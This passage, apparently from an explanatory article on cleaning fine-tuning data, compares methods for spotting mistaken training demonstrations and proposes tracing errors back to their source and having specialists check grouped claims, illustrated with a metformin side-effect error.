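| Pan, Lu and colleagues | People mix the same good and bad behaviour in different proportions | The software can isolate the mistake, unless everyone makes it equally often |
| *RobustFT* | The model's own answers are usually right | The mistake counts as clean if the model makes it too |

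Tracing is less vulnerable because it starts from a fault someone has already recognised. If a pharmacist notices that the tuned model lists low blood sugar as a common side effect of metformin, an influence score or a simple text search could help find the demonstrations that caused the error.

The expert check that Pan, Lu and colleagues use suggests a low-effort way to catch such mistakes before training. Software could group the demonstrations by the claims they make, and a specialist could then check each claim once against an independent source. For the claim about low blood sugar, the specialist would check the official metformin leaflet once, however many writers had made the claim.
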